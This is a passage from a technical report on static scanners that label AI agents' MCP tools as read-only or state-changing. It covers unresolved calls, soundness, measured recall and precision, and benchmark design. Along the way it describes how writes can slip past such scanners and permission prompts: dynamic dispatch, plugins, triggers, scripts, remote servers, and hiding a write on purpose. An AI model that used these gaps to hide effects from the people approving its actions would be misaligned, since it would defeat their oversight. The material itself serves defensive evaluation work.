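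**OAuth scopes** are the only evidence in the table that the service itself enforces. OAuth is a common way to give a program limited access to an account, and a scope is one of the permissions the program receives. If a server's code asks Google only for permission to read mail, Google should refuse any attempt to send mail, whatever the tool's code contains. But permission to write doesn't show that a given tool writes, because a server will often request every permission that any of its tools needs. If the user pastes in an access token during set-up, the scanner can't see what the token permits.

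It would help if services described the effects of their operations directly. The prototype by Adam and colleagues can limit web access only by domain, so it can't distinguish reading a post from writing one. They propose contracts for web services, similar to their synopses of tools.

Until such contracts exist, a scanner could combine the available evidence in roughly this order:

1. If the code shows that the program has permission only to read from the service, label the request a read.
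2. Otherwise, look up the SDK method or the GraphQL operation type.
3. If neither applies, look for the operation in the service's OpenAPI description.
4. If that doesn't settle it, treat PUT, PATCH and DELETE as writes and GET as a read.
5. For a POST, check the words in the path.
6. If they don't help either, report that the effect is unknown.

The fifth step resolves `search_orders`. Its path ends in `/orders/search` and contains no verb that suggests a write, so the scanner labels it a read. When the scanner also follows calls, it flags only `export_report` and `close_account`, for 100% precision and recall on the four tools.

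A perfect score on an example built to show these two errors isn't evidence that the method works in general. The scanner still can't verify that the shop's search changes nothing, since that depends on code on the shop's server. The read-only label on `get_invoice` is also unverified, because it depends on the shop following the HTTP convention that GET requests are read-only.

### The HTTP QUERY method

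QUERY, a newer HTTP method, removes some of the ambiguity. It was a draft in 2025, and the IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 10008, a Proposed Standard. According to InfoQ (2026), it is the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010.

A QUERY request has a body, like a POST, but the standard defines it as safe and idempotent. A client can repeat it after a lost connection, and a cache can store the answer. The standard's reason for the method is that nobody can tell that a POST is only a query without specific knowledge of the server, and a scanner's developer faces nearly the same problem.

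If the shop supported QUERY, its search tool could use this line:

```python
return httpx.request("QUERY", f"{API}/orders/search", json={"text": text}).json()
```

A scanner could then treat the request as a read with about as much confidence as a GET. It would need an entry for the new method and would have to read the method from the first argument.

QUERY won't help much with existing tools. Their code uses POST, and developers can switch only where the service accepts QUERY. A service can indicate support by listing the formats it accepts in an `Accept-Query` response header, but that header is available only at run time. QUERY also doesn't prevent a server from writing. The standard's examples include SQL, and a badly implemented server could run a `DELETE` statement sent in a QUERY request.

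### When flagging every POST makes sense

Despite the low precision, flagging every POST can be the right policy for a host that uses the label only to decide when to prompt the user. In the first invented example, the rule catches 32 writers but also causes needless prompts for 24 readers. If every tool runs once, the rule is worthwhile as long as a missed write is more than 24/32, or 0.75, times as bad as a needless prompt. With only five writers among the 100 tools, that threshold rises to 38/4, or 9.5, but most people would accept ten extra clicks to avoid losing a customer's account.

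But tools don't all run equally often. An agent may search dozens of times before it changes anything. If each read-only tool runs 20 times as often as each tool that writes, the break-even figures become 15 prompts and 190 prompts. The second figure is a lot of prompts if the writes only add a line to a list.

The calculation also assumes that the user reads every prompt. Adam and colleagues name alert fatigue as a weakness of permission prompts. If a user who has approved 100 searches in a row stops only one unwanted write in ten, each break-even figure rises tenfold.

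The policy therefore works best when writes are hard to undo, the read-only tools it flags rarely run, and the scanner has no better evidence. A payments server plausibly meets these conditions. The policy is a poor fit for a research assistant that mostly searches Notion or Elasticsearch, especially because a short list of those services' methods would remove most of the needless prompts.

Treating a POST as a write also works poorly for hosts that use the label to remove tools. If a read-only mode hides everything the scanner flags, the user loses the whole tool to a false positive. With a Notion server that sent its own requests, the user would lose both search and database queries, which are the main reasons to connect it in a read-only mode.

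Prompting only for POST would miss some writes. In the invented example, eight of the 40 tools that write have no literal POST. To miss as few writes as possible, a host would also have to prompt for PUT, PATCH and DELETE, and for every SDK call or request whose effect the scanner can't determine.

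## Code the scanner cannot resolve

An unresolved call is one whose target or behaviour the scanner can't determine from the source it has, such as a POST request with an unclear effect. Following more calls often doesn't help, because the code that matters is in a configuration file, a database or another language, or on someone else's computer.

### Functions and tools that appear only at run time

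A tool can look up a function by name:

```python
import reports

@mcp.tool()
def run_report(kind: str) -> str:
    """Run one of the shop's reports."""
    return getattr(reports, f"report_{kind}")()
```

The model supplies `kind`, so the source doesn't show which function runs. If `reports` belongs to the project, the scanner can find every function in it whose name starts with `report_` and add their effects to the summary. Without the prefix, it would have to add the effects of every function in the module, including any that `reports` imports from elsewhere. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), some MCP servers look up their tools' code this way or build the handlers at run time.

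A configuration file can also choose the code:

```python
def discount(order):
    plugin = importlib.import_module(CONFIG["pricing"])
    return plugin.apply(order)
```

If the repository has a sample configuration that names `standard_pricing`, the scanner can read that module, but the result holds only for that configuration. Another shop might install a plugin that marks each discount code as used. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that source code analysis can't show the settings of a particular deployment.

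Some servers generate the tools themselves. This one, simplified, creates a tool for each operation in the shop's OpenAPI description:

```python
spec = httpx.get(f"{API}/openapi.json").json()

def make_tool(method, path):
    def call(body: dict) -> dict:
        return httpx.request(method, f"{API}{path}", json=body).json()
    return call

for path, operations in spec["paths"].items():
    for method, details in operations.items():
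        mcp.add_tool(make_tool(method, path), name=details["operationId"])
```

When a server creates its tools by looping over an API description, its source contains none of the tools' names, and all the tools share one body. If the description is a file in the repository, the scanner can go through the same loop and judge each operation by its method, path and summary. But a server that downloads the description when it starts can gain a tool that deletes orders without any change to its code. A table of tools in the source is easier to analyze, but *kiff-scan* lists dispatch tables with JSON schemas among the forms it doesn't resolve.

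### Databases and scripts

A trigger is code that a database runs when a table changes. Here is one in SQL:

```sql
CREATE TRIGGER tidy AFTER INSERT ON notes
BEGIN
    DELETE FROM notes WHERE created < date('now', '-30 days');
END;
```

With this trigger in place, a tool that adds a note also deletes every note more than 30 days old. The scanner finds only the tool's `INSERT` statement, so it reports a write when the tool is destructive. Triggers normally respond to changes, so they rarely turn a read into a write, but a stored procedure can, as with `SELECT archive_orders()` earlier. The scanner could parse trigger and procedure definitions if the project includes the SQL that sets up the database, but an administrator may have added some by hand.

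Scripts cause a similar problem:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def disk_report() -> str:
    """Report how much disk space the shop uses."""
    return subprocess.run(["./usage.sh"], capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

```sh
#!/bin/sh
find /srv/shop/exports -mtime +7 -delete
du -sh /srv/shop
```

The script `usage.sh` deletes old exports before it measures the folder. A Python analyser stops at the script, and no general list of programs will include it. Adam and colleagues suggest extending their prototype with a separate analysis of shell commands. Compiled libraries need their own analysis too.

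### Code that changes or runs elsewhere

A label can also become wrong after a correct scan. This line in a Python project's list of requirements accepts any version of a package from 2.0 onwards:

```
crm-client>=2.0
```

Suppose the scanner reads version 2.3 of `crm-client`, where `crm.get_contact()` only fetches a contact. If version 2.4 also merges duplicate contacts, a tool that calls this function will start changing state once the new version is installed. Pinning `crm-client==2.3` prevents that for this package, and a scan report can list the versions it covers.

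Google's scanner Capslock reports which capabilities a package has, such as file or network access. In *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, McClintock and Dethridge found that fewer than 2% of version updates to Go packages add a capability. If the rate were 2% and updates were independent, a project that installs 50 updates a year would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one that adds a capability. The figure leaves out some changes that matter for a read-only label, because Capslock uses a single capability for both reading and modifying files.

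Users of a remote server may have no code to scan. In Afsar's snapshot of the official registry on 22 August 2026, 12,004 of 24,135 servers (49.7%) were available only remotely, up from 42.6% on 14 July. These figures rely on what publishers declare, and two snapshots are too few to establish a trend. Some of these servers may have public source code, but users normally can't confirm that the operator runs that version. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which hardware on the server proves which program is running. Without attestation, the label depends on trusting the operator.

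A developer can also use any of these arrangements to hide a write on purpose, so static analysis is a weak defence against developers who do this.

### Soundness

An analysis is sound for effects if it never omits an effect that a tool could have, though it may list effects that never happen. A sound scanner therefore has to assume that every unresolved call could have any effect. For example, it has to treat `discount` as able to delete files, because nothing in the source rules out a plugin that does.

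Working out which function a call will run is much easier in Rust than in Python or JavaScript. Rust's compiler knows the type of every value, which settles the target of most calls, and a Rust program can't normally look up a function by a name stored in a string or replace a function while running. The difficult cases have recognisable forms. *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) describes Cargo Scan, a tool for reviewing Rust packages. It flags unsafe code, calls into other languages, and every place where the program creates a function pointer or a closure (a function that can use variables from the code around it). A reviewer checks a closure where the code creates it, so the tool doesn't have to find every place that might call it.

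Python's types don't settle most call targets, as *PyFlow* notes, and one line such as `obj.attr[key].method(args)` can break down into five or more operations. The class of `obj` can define its own code for several of them. Python code can also replace a function in another module:

```python
httpx.get = with_retries(httpx.get)
```

After this line, any code that calls `httpx.get` runs the wrapper that `with_retries` returned. JavaScript allows the same kind of replacement, and both Python and JavaScript have `eval()`. A sound scanner can rely on its catalogue entry for `httpx.get` only after it rules out such a line anywhere in the program and its packages.

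Most static analysis tools don't assume the worst about code they can't resolve. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by program analysis researchers, reports that they know of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that is fully sound. Such tools typically cover common language features thoroughly and treat a few difficult ones, such as `eval()`, as if they did nothing. The researchers defend this because worst-case assumptions usually make the results too imprecise to use. That is reasonable for a bug finder, which is useful even if it misses some bugs. It is riskier for a scanner that assigns read-only labels, because if the scanner misses an effect, the host may run the tool without prompting the user.

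A "no sink found" result does not show that a tool is read-only, because the scanner may have been unable to read the code. Huang and colleagues ran the static part of mcp-sec-audit on nine vulnerable example servers. It flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, even though one contained an explicit `eval()`. A host that treated the empty results as "read-only" would have trusted all seven. kiff-scan avoids this mistake by reporting code in languages it cannot analyze as unsupported rather than clean.

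### Three labels instead of two

A scanner can keep the two results apart with a third label:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| State-changing | The tool can reach a known sink through calls that the scanner has resolved |
| Read-only | The scanner has resolved every call the tool can reach, and none of them changes state |
| Unknown | The tool reaches no known sink but has at least one unresolved call |

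A catalogue of sinks is enough to label a tool state-changing, but to label one read-only the scanner also needs a list of functions it can assume are harmless, such as `len()` and `json.loads()`. If a function is on neither list and its source is missing, the scanner cannot resolve calls to it.

The scanner classifies a tool as unknown when it cannot determine whether any permitted argument makes the tool change state, as with `discount`. `run_sql` is state-changing, even though its effect depends on its argument, because the scanner can determine that some permitted argument deletes data.

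Unresolved calls pass up to callers in the same way as effects, so the scanner can collect them in the same rounds as the effect summary. Take three tools that share helpers:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def order_total(number: int) -> float:
    """Return an order's total before discounts."""
    return load(number)["total"]

@mcp.tool()
def order_price(number: int) -> float:
    """Return an order's price after discounts."""
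    return discount(load(number))

@mcp.tool()
def confirm_order(number: int) -> str:
    """Confirm an order at its current price."""
    save_price(number, discount(load(number)))
    return "Confirmed"
```

Suppose `load` runs a fixed `SELECT` on an ordinary table, `save_price` runs a fixed `UPDATE`, and `discount` loads the pricing plugin.

| Tool | Known changes | Unresolved | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
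| `order_total` | None | Nothing | Read-only |
| `order_price` | None | The pricing plugin | Unknown |
| `confirm_order` | Database write | The pricing plugin | State-changing |

A known write takes priority over an unresolved call, because `confirm_order` changes state whatever the plugin does. The scanner should still report the plugin, which might delete something and make the tool destructive.

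Some scanners built for other purposes already flag code they can't resolve. candor, an effect scanner for Rust from a small developer, marks a function as Unknown if it calls a function stored in a dispatch table or an object's field, and passes that mark up to callers. *Caveats*, a page in the documentation for Google's Capslock, says that the tool reports most uses of reflection, and any use of other programs or native code, as separate capabilities so that the user knows something may be missing. Capslock also has an "unanalyzed" category for code paths it can't handle. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* lists versions for Go, Rust and Java, but none for Python or JavaScript.

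The Unknown label helps only where the scanner detects the gap. candor silently misses some effects, such as those of clean-up code that Rust runs when an object goes out of use, because the source contains no call to that code. It also prints a list of dependencies it has no information about, and warns that effects through them are invisible rather than Unknown. Under the conditions in the table above, a function that calls one of those dependencies couldn't get the read-only label.

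### Would most tools be unknown?

One objection is that nearly every tool calls a library or service the scanner can't read. If most tools were labeled unknown, a host would prompt the user almost as often as it does without labels.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried their rule for doubtful verdicts on a collection of Python packages, treating public functions and constructors as entry points. The rule changed all 5,322 "unreachable" verdicts to "unknown", because it applied to any name that starts with an underscore and every remaining function had such a name. Gaps can be common even in Go, which is easier to analyse. For one module, deps.dev lists 142 indirect entries as "unanalyzed", more than for any actual capability.

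Other results are more encouraging. *Defensive Points-To Analysis* (Smaragdakis and Kastrinis, 2018) describes a Java analysis that works out which objects each variable can refer to. It makes worst-case assumptions about reflection and unreadable code, and returns an empty answer when it cannot tell. It still gave guaranteed answers for 34–74% of the local variables that a conventional, unsound analysis covered. Zoghbi and colleagues found no potentially dangerous effects in 3,434 of the 10,000 most-used Rust packages, even though Cargo Scan counts file reads and new closures as effects.

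Neither result carries over directly to agent tools. Java and Rust are easier to analyse than Python, and many libraries only perform computations, whereas agents often need tools to reach external systems. A scanner also has to resolve every call a tool reaches. If it resolves 95% of calls and a tool reaches 20, the chance that it resolves all 20 is about 36%, assuming the calls are independent. At 99%, the chance is about 82%.

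That steep rise is the best argument for writing models of common libraries, which describe what each library's functions do. Tools tend to rely on the same popular libraries, so one model can resolve calls in many projects. candor can produce such models with less work by scanning a dependency's source separately and reusing the report. These models don't help with plugins or remote servers.

Reporting the unresolved call also makes the label more useful. With "Unknown, because `CONFIG["pricing"]` names the module to load", a reviewer knows what to check, and if 40 tools on a server share a dispatcher, one answer may settle several of them. Cargo Scan similarly asks a developer to mark each flagged effect as safe, unsafe or dependent on the caller. When its creators reviewed a popular HTTP library and its dependencies, they could decide 69.2% of cases from the surrounding code and had to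 inspect a median of 0.2% of the lines. They knew the tool well and Rust's types helped considerably, so a reviewer of Python servers should expect to read more. Users can't be expected to do this kind of review when they see a confirmation dialog.

The remaining choice is what a host does with the tools that stay unknown. It can treat them as state-changing when it decides whether to prompt, while the scanner's report keeps the two labels separate. Suppose that 30 of 100 tools reach a known sink, 30 are fully resolved and harmless, and 40 are unknown, of which 10 really change state. These are invented numbers:

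| Policy | Tools that cause a prompt | State-changing tools missed | Harmless tools with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unknown as read-only | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Treat unknown as state-changing | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| The same, after models resolve half the unknown tools | 55 | 0 | 15 |
| Prompt for everything | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The objection is right that labeling a tool unknown avoids no prompts, since only tools the scanner labels read-only can skip them. But treating unknown tools as state-changing still halves the needless prompts in this example without missing a write, as long as the read-only labels are sound. It would avoid no prompts on a server that sends every call through a dispatcher the scanner cannot resolve.

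MCP has no value for "unknown", but a developer can leave out `readOnlyHint` and rely on the protocol's pessimistic default. A client then can't tell whether a scanner failed to resolve the tool or nobody examined it.

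## How accurate the scanners have been measured to be

A host that skips the prompt for tools labelled read-only depends on that label being right, but few people have measured how often it is wrong. The most direct evidence comes from an audit by Yao and colleagues, in which their scanner missed 83% of the destructive tools in the repositories they checked. Most other published figures come from the scanners' own developers or from studies of security flaws.

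### An audit of 40 repositories

For their audit, Yao and colleagues drew 40 repositories at random from their sample of 1,000, taking 10 from the 200 with the most stars and 30 from the rest. Their scanner had extracted no tools from 11 of the 40. The audit used all 1,519 tools that at least one of two language models listed, and 319 of these were destructive.

| Stage | Destructive tools left | Lost at this stage | Recall of this stage |
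|---|---|---|---|
| On the models' lists | 319 | | |
| Extracted by the scanner | 188 | 131 | 59% |
| Flagged by the scanner | 54 | 134 | 29% |

Overall recall is 54/319, or 17%.

A better catalogue of sinks would not help with the 131 tools that the scanner never extracted. Even if the scanner correctly classified every tool it did extract, its recall on these repositories would be only 59%.

This scanner looks for signs in names, annotations, descriptions and confirmation code, so the 29% in the second stage doesn't measure sink matching. Sink matching might do better or worse on the same tools. It would catch a tool called `tidy_notes` that has none of those signs but calls `os.remove()` in its body. If it scanned only the body, it would miss a tool called `delete_note` that leaves the deletion to a helper, though this scanner would catch that tool by its name.

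Sixty of the 265 missed tools had a destructive annotation. The scanner normally flags tools with that annotation, so it must have failed to detect either the tool or its annotation. Some servers set annotations through a shared constant or a lookup table, which a scanner can easily miss.

The absence of a flag was almost no evidence that a tool was safe. At least 18% of the tools without a flag were destructive (265 of 1,465, if every flag was correct), compared with 21% of all the tools.

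The flags were more reliable. The researchers separately examined 366 flagged tools and found that 269 (73%) were destructive. They deliberately oversampled tools with rare kinds of confirmation step, so 73% isn't a clean estimate of precision.

The 17% is also less certain than a count of 319 tools suggests. Tools in one repository tend to share a registration style, so a scanner finds or misses them together, and all the missed tools came from 17 repositories. Popular projects make up a quarter of the audit but only about 1% of the 17,554 eligible repositories. The audit counts only destructive tools, so it leaves out tools whose changes are easy to reverse, such as one that adds a calendar event.

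### How far to trust the labels

GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon labelled the 366 flagged tools without seeing each other's labels. They agreed on whether the tool was destructive for 89% of them. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, reread the code to settle the disagreements.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most of the tools were destructive. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

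Yao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70, which implies chance agreement of about 63%, since (0.89 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63) = 0.70. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.70 is decent, but a fair number of labels could still be wrong.

These figures cover only flagged tools. The paper gives no separate agreement figure for the missed tools, which may be harder to label because many come from wrappers or tables that put the code far from the registration.

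Two people then labelled 60 of the flagged tools without seeing the models' labels. Of the 56 they were sure about, they agreed with the models on 51. In all five disagreements, the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for such cases would remove about 12% of the destructive tools. Even if all of these were among the tools missed in the audit, recall would rise only from 17% to 19%.

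The researchers also ran a test with known answers. They copied 23 repositories, edited 20 tools in them and left four others unchanged as controls, then wrote 30 small servers from scratch. Both models classified all of these correctly. The edits changed how a tool asks for confirmation, for example by moving a fallback into a helper function. The result shows that the models can follow code into helpers, but the test didn't measure whether they can tell a destructive tool from a harmless one.

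### What the developers report

*reachscan* has a false-positive rate of 0.47%, according to its developers, who labelled about 3,900 findings in ten large open-source projects, including AutoGPT, LangChain and CrewAI. About 18 of those findings were wrong. The rate ranges from zero for file access and dynamic code to 1.9% for shell commands.

"False-positive rate" here appears to mean the share of findings that are wrong, rather than the share of harmless items that the scanner flags. If so, the precision is about 99.5%. But a finding only has to identify a capability correctly, so reporting a weather lookup as able to send data presumably counts as correct. The audit doesn't report recall, and because it treats file access as one category, it doesn't show how often reachscan confuses reading a file with writing one.

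All 11 of *kiff-scan*'s findings in the ten labelled repositories were correct, but it missed six in other modules, so its precision is 100% and its recall 65%. With so few findings, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 74% to 100% for precision and from 41% to 83% for recall. The developers warn that the set is too small to characterise the scanner.

Because kiff-scan follows calls within a file, its 65% recall isn't a figure for body-only matching either. The recall also depends on which repositories the developers chose. They included four where they knew that destructive calls in other files would cause misses, and including more or fewer of these would have changed the result.

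In one repository, version 0.1.1 of kiff-scan made 12 findings, ten of them wrong, and missed both dangerous tools. Version 0.2.0 made four findings on the same code, all correct, and found both tools. This is a real improvement, but a scanner is likely to do better on code its developers have already used to improve it than on code they have never seen.

*Agent Audit* reports the highest recall, 95%, with a precision of 87%. Its developers built a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 vulnerabilities, and their scanner found 40 of them with six false positives. On the same samples, Semgrep found 10 vulnerabilities and Bandit, a security scanner for Python, found 11.

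Much of that gap comes from differences in what the scanners look for. Ten of the vulnerabilities are in MCP configuration, which Semgrep and Bandit don't cover, and 12 are exposed credentials. The 19 vulnerabilities that let an attacker inject or run code are the closest match to sink detection. Agent Audit found all 19, Bandit found 58% and Semgrep found 47%.

Agent Audit's data-flow check only tracks data within a single function, so its perfect score on those 19 suggests that few, if any, of them required tracking data between functions. If so, the benchmark can't measure how much a scanner misses by not doing this.

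### Why low false positives say nothing about misses

Semgrep and Bandit had no false positives on that benchmark, which is 100% precision, but they missed about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities. Misses don't lower precision because it depends only on what a scanner flags. A scanner that looked only for `os.remove()` would have almost perfect precision and would miss every email, shell command and database write.

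Improving precision can lower recall. If a developer removes `save()` from the catalogue because it causes false positives, the scanner will miss the database writes that use it. A very low false-positive rate may partly reflect such choices.

Precision also takes much less work to measure. A developer only has to check the scanner's findings, whereas measuring recall means going through the code where the scanner found nothing. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 survey of 246 static security analysers, reflects this, counting 182 papers that report how many vulnerabilities a tool detected, 43 that report precision and 39 that report recall.

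### What studies of security scanners found

Independent researchers have mostly tested scanners that look for vulnerabilities or malicious code. Their results help in judging how far to trust an alert or a clean report, but recall for vulnerabilities can't be compared with recall for destructive tools.

**Alerts are often wrong.** *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) collected 64,611 MCP servers and studied what existing security scanners report about them. The scanners called 96.89% of the servers risky, which hardly helps anyone choose between them. Fewer than half of the alerts in a hand-checked sample were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results.

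Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, shows how much precision depends on what a pattern looks for. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for 31 text patterns and labelled 294 of the resulting findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes. Overall, 56% were correct. Four of the classes show the range:

| What the patterns look for | Correct findings out of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
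| A dependency with no fixed version | 39 | 93% |
| A caller's access token passed on to another service | 33 | 79% |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 | 24% |
| Command or code injection | 7 | 17% |

A pattern can detect a missing version number from a single line, but it can't trace where a command's text comes from, which determines whether the command is open to injection. Some of the 35 false injection alerts may still have pointed at real shell commands, which would often be enough to label a tool as state-changing.

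**A small miss rate can still mean low recall.** Kraishan also inspected 120 files with no findings and found a real problem in two of them, a miss rate of 1.7%. Recall in the labelled sample was 94% to 100% for each class. But that sample has 294 findings and only 120 files without findings, whereas the full scan produced 4,719 findings from 248,817 files, so recall across the full scan could be much lower.

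Recall looks very different when the sample results are scaled up to all the files. If 56% of the 4,719 findings were correct, the scanner found about 2,600 real problems. If 1.7% of the roughly 244,000 other files contained a missed problem, it missed about 4,100, and its recall was about 39%. Kraishan's 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.5% to 5.9%, which gives a recall from 68% down to 16%. This calculation is rough because it treats the 120 files as a random sample and ignores differences between the classes. Kraishan doesn't estimate recall for the whole population and says that it can't be identified from the data.

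**General rules miss many flaws in agent software.** In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built OpenClawBench from 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer. They based scanning rules on the older advisories and tested them on 217 newer ones, which they collected after finishing the rules.

| Scanner | Advisories detected out of 217 | Recall |
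|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro, standard rules | 47 | 21.7% |
| CodeQL, standard security rules | 30 | 13.8% |
| Either of the two | 68 | 31.3% |
| Semgrep Pro with the new rules | 145 | 66.8% |
| CodeQL with the new rules | 163 | 75.1% |

With the standard rules, Semgrep and CodeQL had only nine detections in common. Even these percentages may be too high, because any finding in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw counted as a detection. The new rules greatly improved detection but also raised many false alarms. On a current version of OpenClaw, only three of the 25 findings sampled from each scanner (12%) were correct.

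These flaws are in the program that runs the agent, including the parts that load extensions and check permissions. Many are missing checks, which are harder to catalogue than a call that deletes a file. The study is good evidence that rules written for ordinary web applications transfer poorly to agents, but it provides little evidence about how often a scanner misses a deletion in a tool.

**Different scanners mostly flag different skills.** *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend an agent. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, a static scanner searches for dangerous patterns, and SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and permissions. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. For each pair of scanners, both flagged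 at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

The overlap is low partly because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static scanner only 4,434, which limited the overlap to about 13% at most. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills but 79% of those the static scanner flagged, so the two agree more than one would think from the overlap alone.

Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right. The dataset's final verdicts can't settle this either, because they come from an automated review, almost always by a language model. Scanners designed to detect different things could also disagree even if each works well. A clean report from a malware scanner therefore isn't evidence that a tool is read-only.

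**Tool descriptions alone reveal little.** Cisco's mcp-scanner, in the configuration tested by *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), reads a server's list of tools but not their code. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), a scanner from Invariant Labs detected four of 120 malicious servers that the researchers had generated, and all four had poisoned tool descriptions. Detecting tampering is different from detecting ordinary writes, but both can happen in code that the descriptions don't mention.

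### The missing figure

None of these studies measures the recall of body-only sink matching on agent tools, meaning the share of state-changing tools it catches. A brief search found no independent figure, though one may exist. Until one is found, any specific estimate, such as 30% or 80%, would be unsupported.

A body-only scan has to clear three hurdles to flag a tool. It has to find the tool, the tool's own body has to contain a sink, and the catalogue has to recognise that sink. So

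recall = *f* × *b* × *m*

where *f* is the share of state-changing tools that the scanner finds, *b* is the share of those with a sink in their own body, and *m* is the share of those whose sink the catalogue recognises. The audit by Yao and colleagues gives 59% for *f* with one scanner and one set of repositories, counting only destructive tools. The other two factors remain unknown. Measuring *b* doesn't even require a scanner, since a person can record where each tool's sinks are.

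### A test that would supply it

A test of static scanners should draw its repositories at random from a registry, not from a list of well-known projects. Afsar found that 66.7% of servers in a hand-picked set started successfully, compared with 48.8% of a random sample. The test also shouldn't require servers to run, because that would exclude about half of the random sample.

The sample should contain whole repositories, each fixed at one version. In Afsar's sample, the median server had eight tools and the largest had 300, so one large project could dominate the result. Reporting recall both per tool and averaged per repository would show whether one did. Confidence intervals should be calculated with the repository as the unit of sampling.

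Two people should separately list every tool by hand, without seeing the scanner's output, and then compare lists. They can use the overlap to estimate how many tools both of them missed. If one person lists 180 tools, the other lists 170 and 153 are on both lists, the estimated total is 180 × 170 / 153 = 200. Their combined list has 197 tools, so about three are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because a tool that one person overlooks is often hard for the other to find too.

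Labels should describe what a tool's code can reach, because labels based on the tool's name would favour scanners that also use names. The labeller follows the calls by hand and records each effect and the chain of calls that leads to it. The pure, read, write and destructive scale from Kovalenko and Redchych would work, with an extra label for tools whose effect the labeller can't determine from the source. Two people should label each tool independently, using a guide that settles in advance how to label cases such as logs, caches and charges.

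The researchers could also test the labellers on code whose effects are already known. They could move a deletion from a tool's body into a helper function, then into another file, and check whether the labellers still find it. Unlike the edits in the audit, these changes would test the effect labels directly.

**Researchers should check tools that the scanner doesn't flag.** *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives the same advice for scanners that search records of AI behaviour. If there are too many tools to label, a random sample of the unflagged ones is enough to estimate how many the scanner missed. For example, a scanner might flag 300 tools from a hand-made list of 2,000, with 240 of those flags correct. If the researchers label 400 of the other 1,700 and find that 20 (5%) change state, the scanner missed about 85 tools in total, and its recall is about 240/325,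 or 74%. Even if the tools are independent, the 95% interval for recall is roughly 65% to 81%.

**Report where the misses happen.** Here are invented results for a body-only scan, arranged by how many calls separate each state-changing tool from its nearest sink:

| Nearest sink | State-changing tools | Found by the scanner | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool's own body | 120 | 100 | 85 |
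| One call away | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Two calls away | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Three or more calls away | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 240 | 85 |

Recall is 85/300, or 28%, which is 80% × 42% × 85% in the formula above. A perfect catalogue would raise it to only 33%, and finding every tool to 34%. If the scanner followed every call and recognised 85% of the sinks it reached, recall would be 68%. Different numbers could change which improvement would help most, so a single total is of limited use to the scanner's developer.

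Each category of sink needs the same table. A scanner might recognise nearly all file deletions but few mail libraries, and an average would hide that from someone worried about email. Tools that the scanner labels unknown also need their own column, with recall calculated once counting them as state-changing and once counting them as read-only.

This much detail requires a large sample. With 50 state-changing tools in a cell, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Five categories and four depths make 20 cells, which would need 1,000 state-changing tools. If 21% of tools qualify and a repository has 38 tools on average, as in the audit, finding that many would take about 125 repositories. It would take more if the tools were spread unevenly across the cells, and fewer if all state-changing tools were counted rather than only the destructive ones.

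As with OpenClawBench, the scanner's rules should be final before anyone collects the test cases. The researchers could release half of the labelled repositories for developers to learn from and keep the other half private for scoring later versions. Otherwise a scanner's recall could improve just because its developers had added the sinks it missed last time.

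## Checking a static label by other means

A host that relies on a static scanner's read-only labels also needs other evidence. This can come from the developer's own declarations, a language model's reading of the code, a test run or a sandbox. A check is most useful when it makes mistakes on different tools than the scanner does.

### Comparing the code with what the developer declared

The easiest way to check a static label is to compare it with the tool's description. The body-only scan labelled `close_account` read-only, but the tool's description is "Close a customer's account", so anyone who compared the two would have doubted the label. This comparison catches a missed write when the developer described the write openly. If the description omits the write, it matches the incorrect label and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

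*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* measures how often tool descriptions and code disagree. The researchers' program, DCIChecker, collects each tool's name, parameters and description. It also gathers the tool's own function, the project functions it reaches within three levels, and a list of sensitive calls such as `os.remove()`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with the code. One prompt asks whether they are consistent, and another asks whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the model is given a third prompt to decide between them.

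Of 17,030 Python tools with a usable description and code, DCIChecker found a mismatch in 1,907, or 11.2%. The paper's headline figure of 9.93% includes tools with no description in the total. At least one tool with a mismatch appeared on 35% of the servers.

Most of these mismatches aren't hidden writes. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description that mentions features the code lacks. Undeclared side effects are the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools. This group includes data leaks and heavy resource use as well as changes to persistent state. It also misses some hidden changes, because each tool is counted only under its main type of mismatch. So the 470 tools, or 2.8% of those checked, give only a rough estimate of how common undisclosed changes are.

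One tool in the study sends a document to an outside service and, according to its description, returns the text. A reader of the description would take it for a lookup, but the tool also leaves JSON files on the disk. The researchers class this as a resource problem, though under a labelling guide that counts leftover files, the tool changes state.

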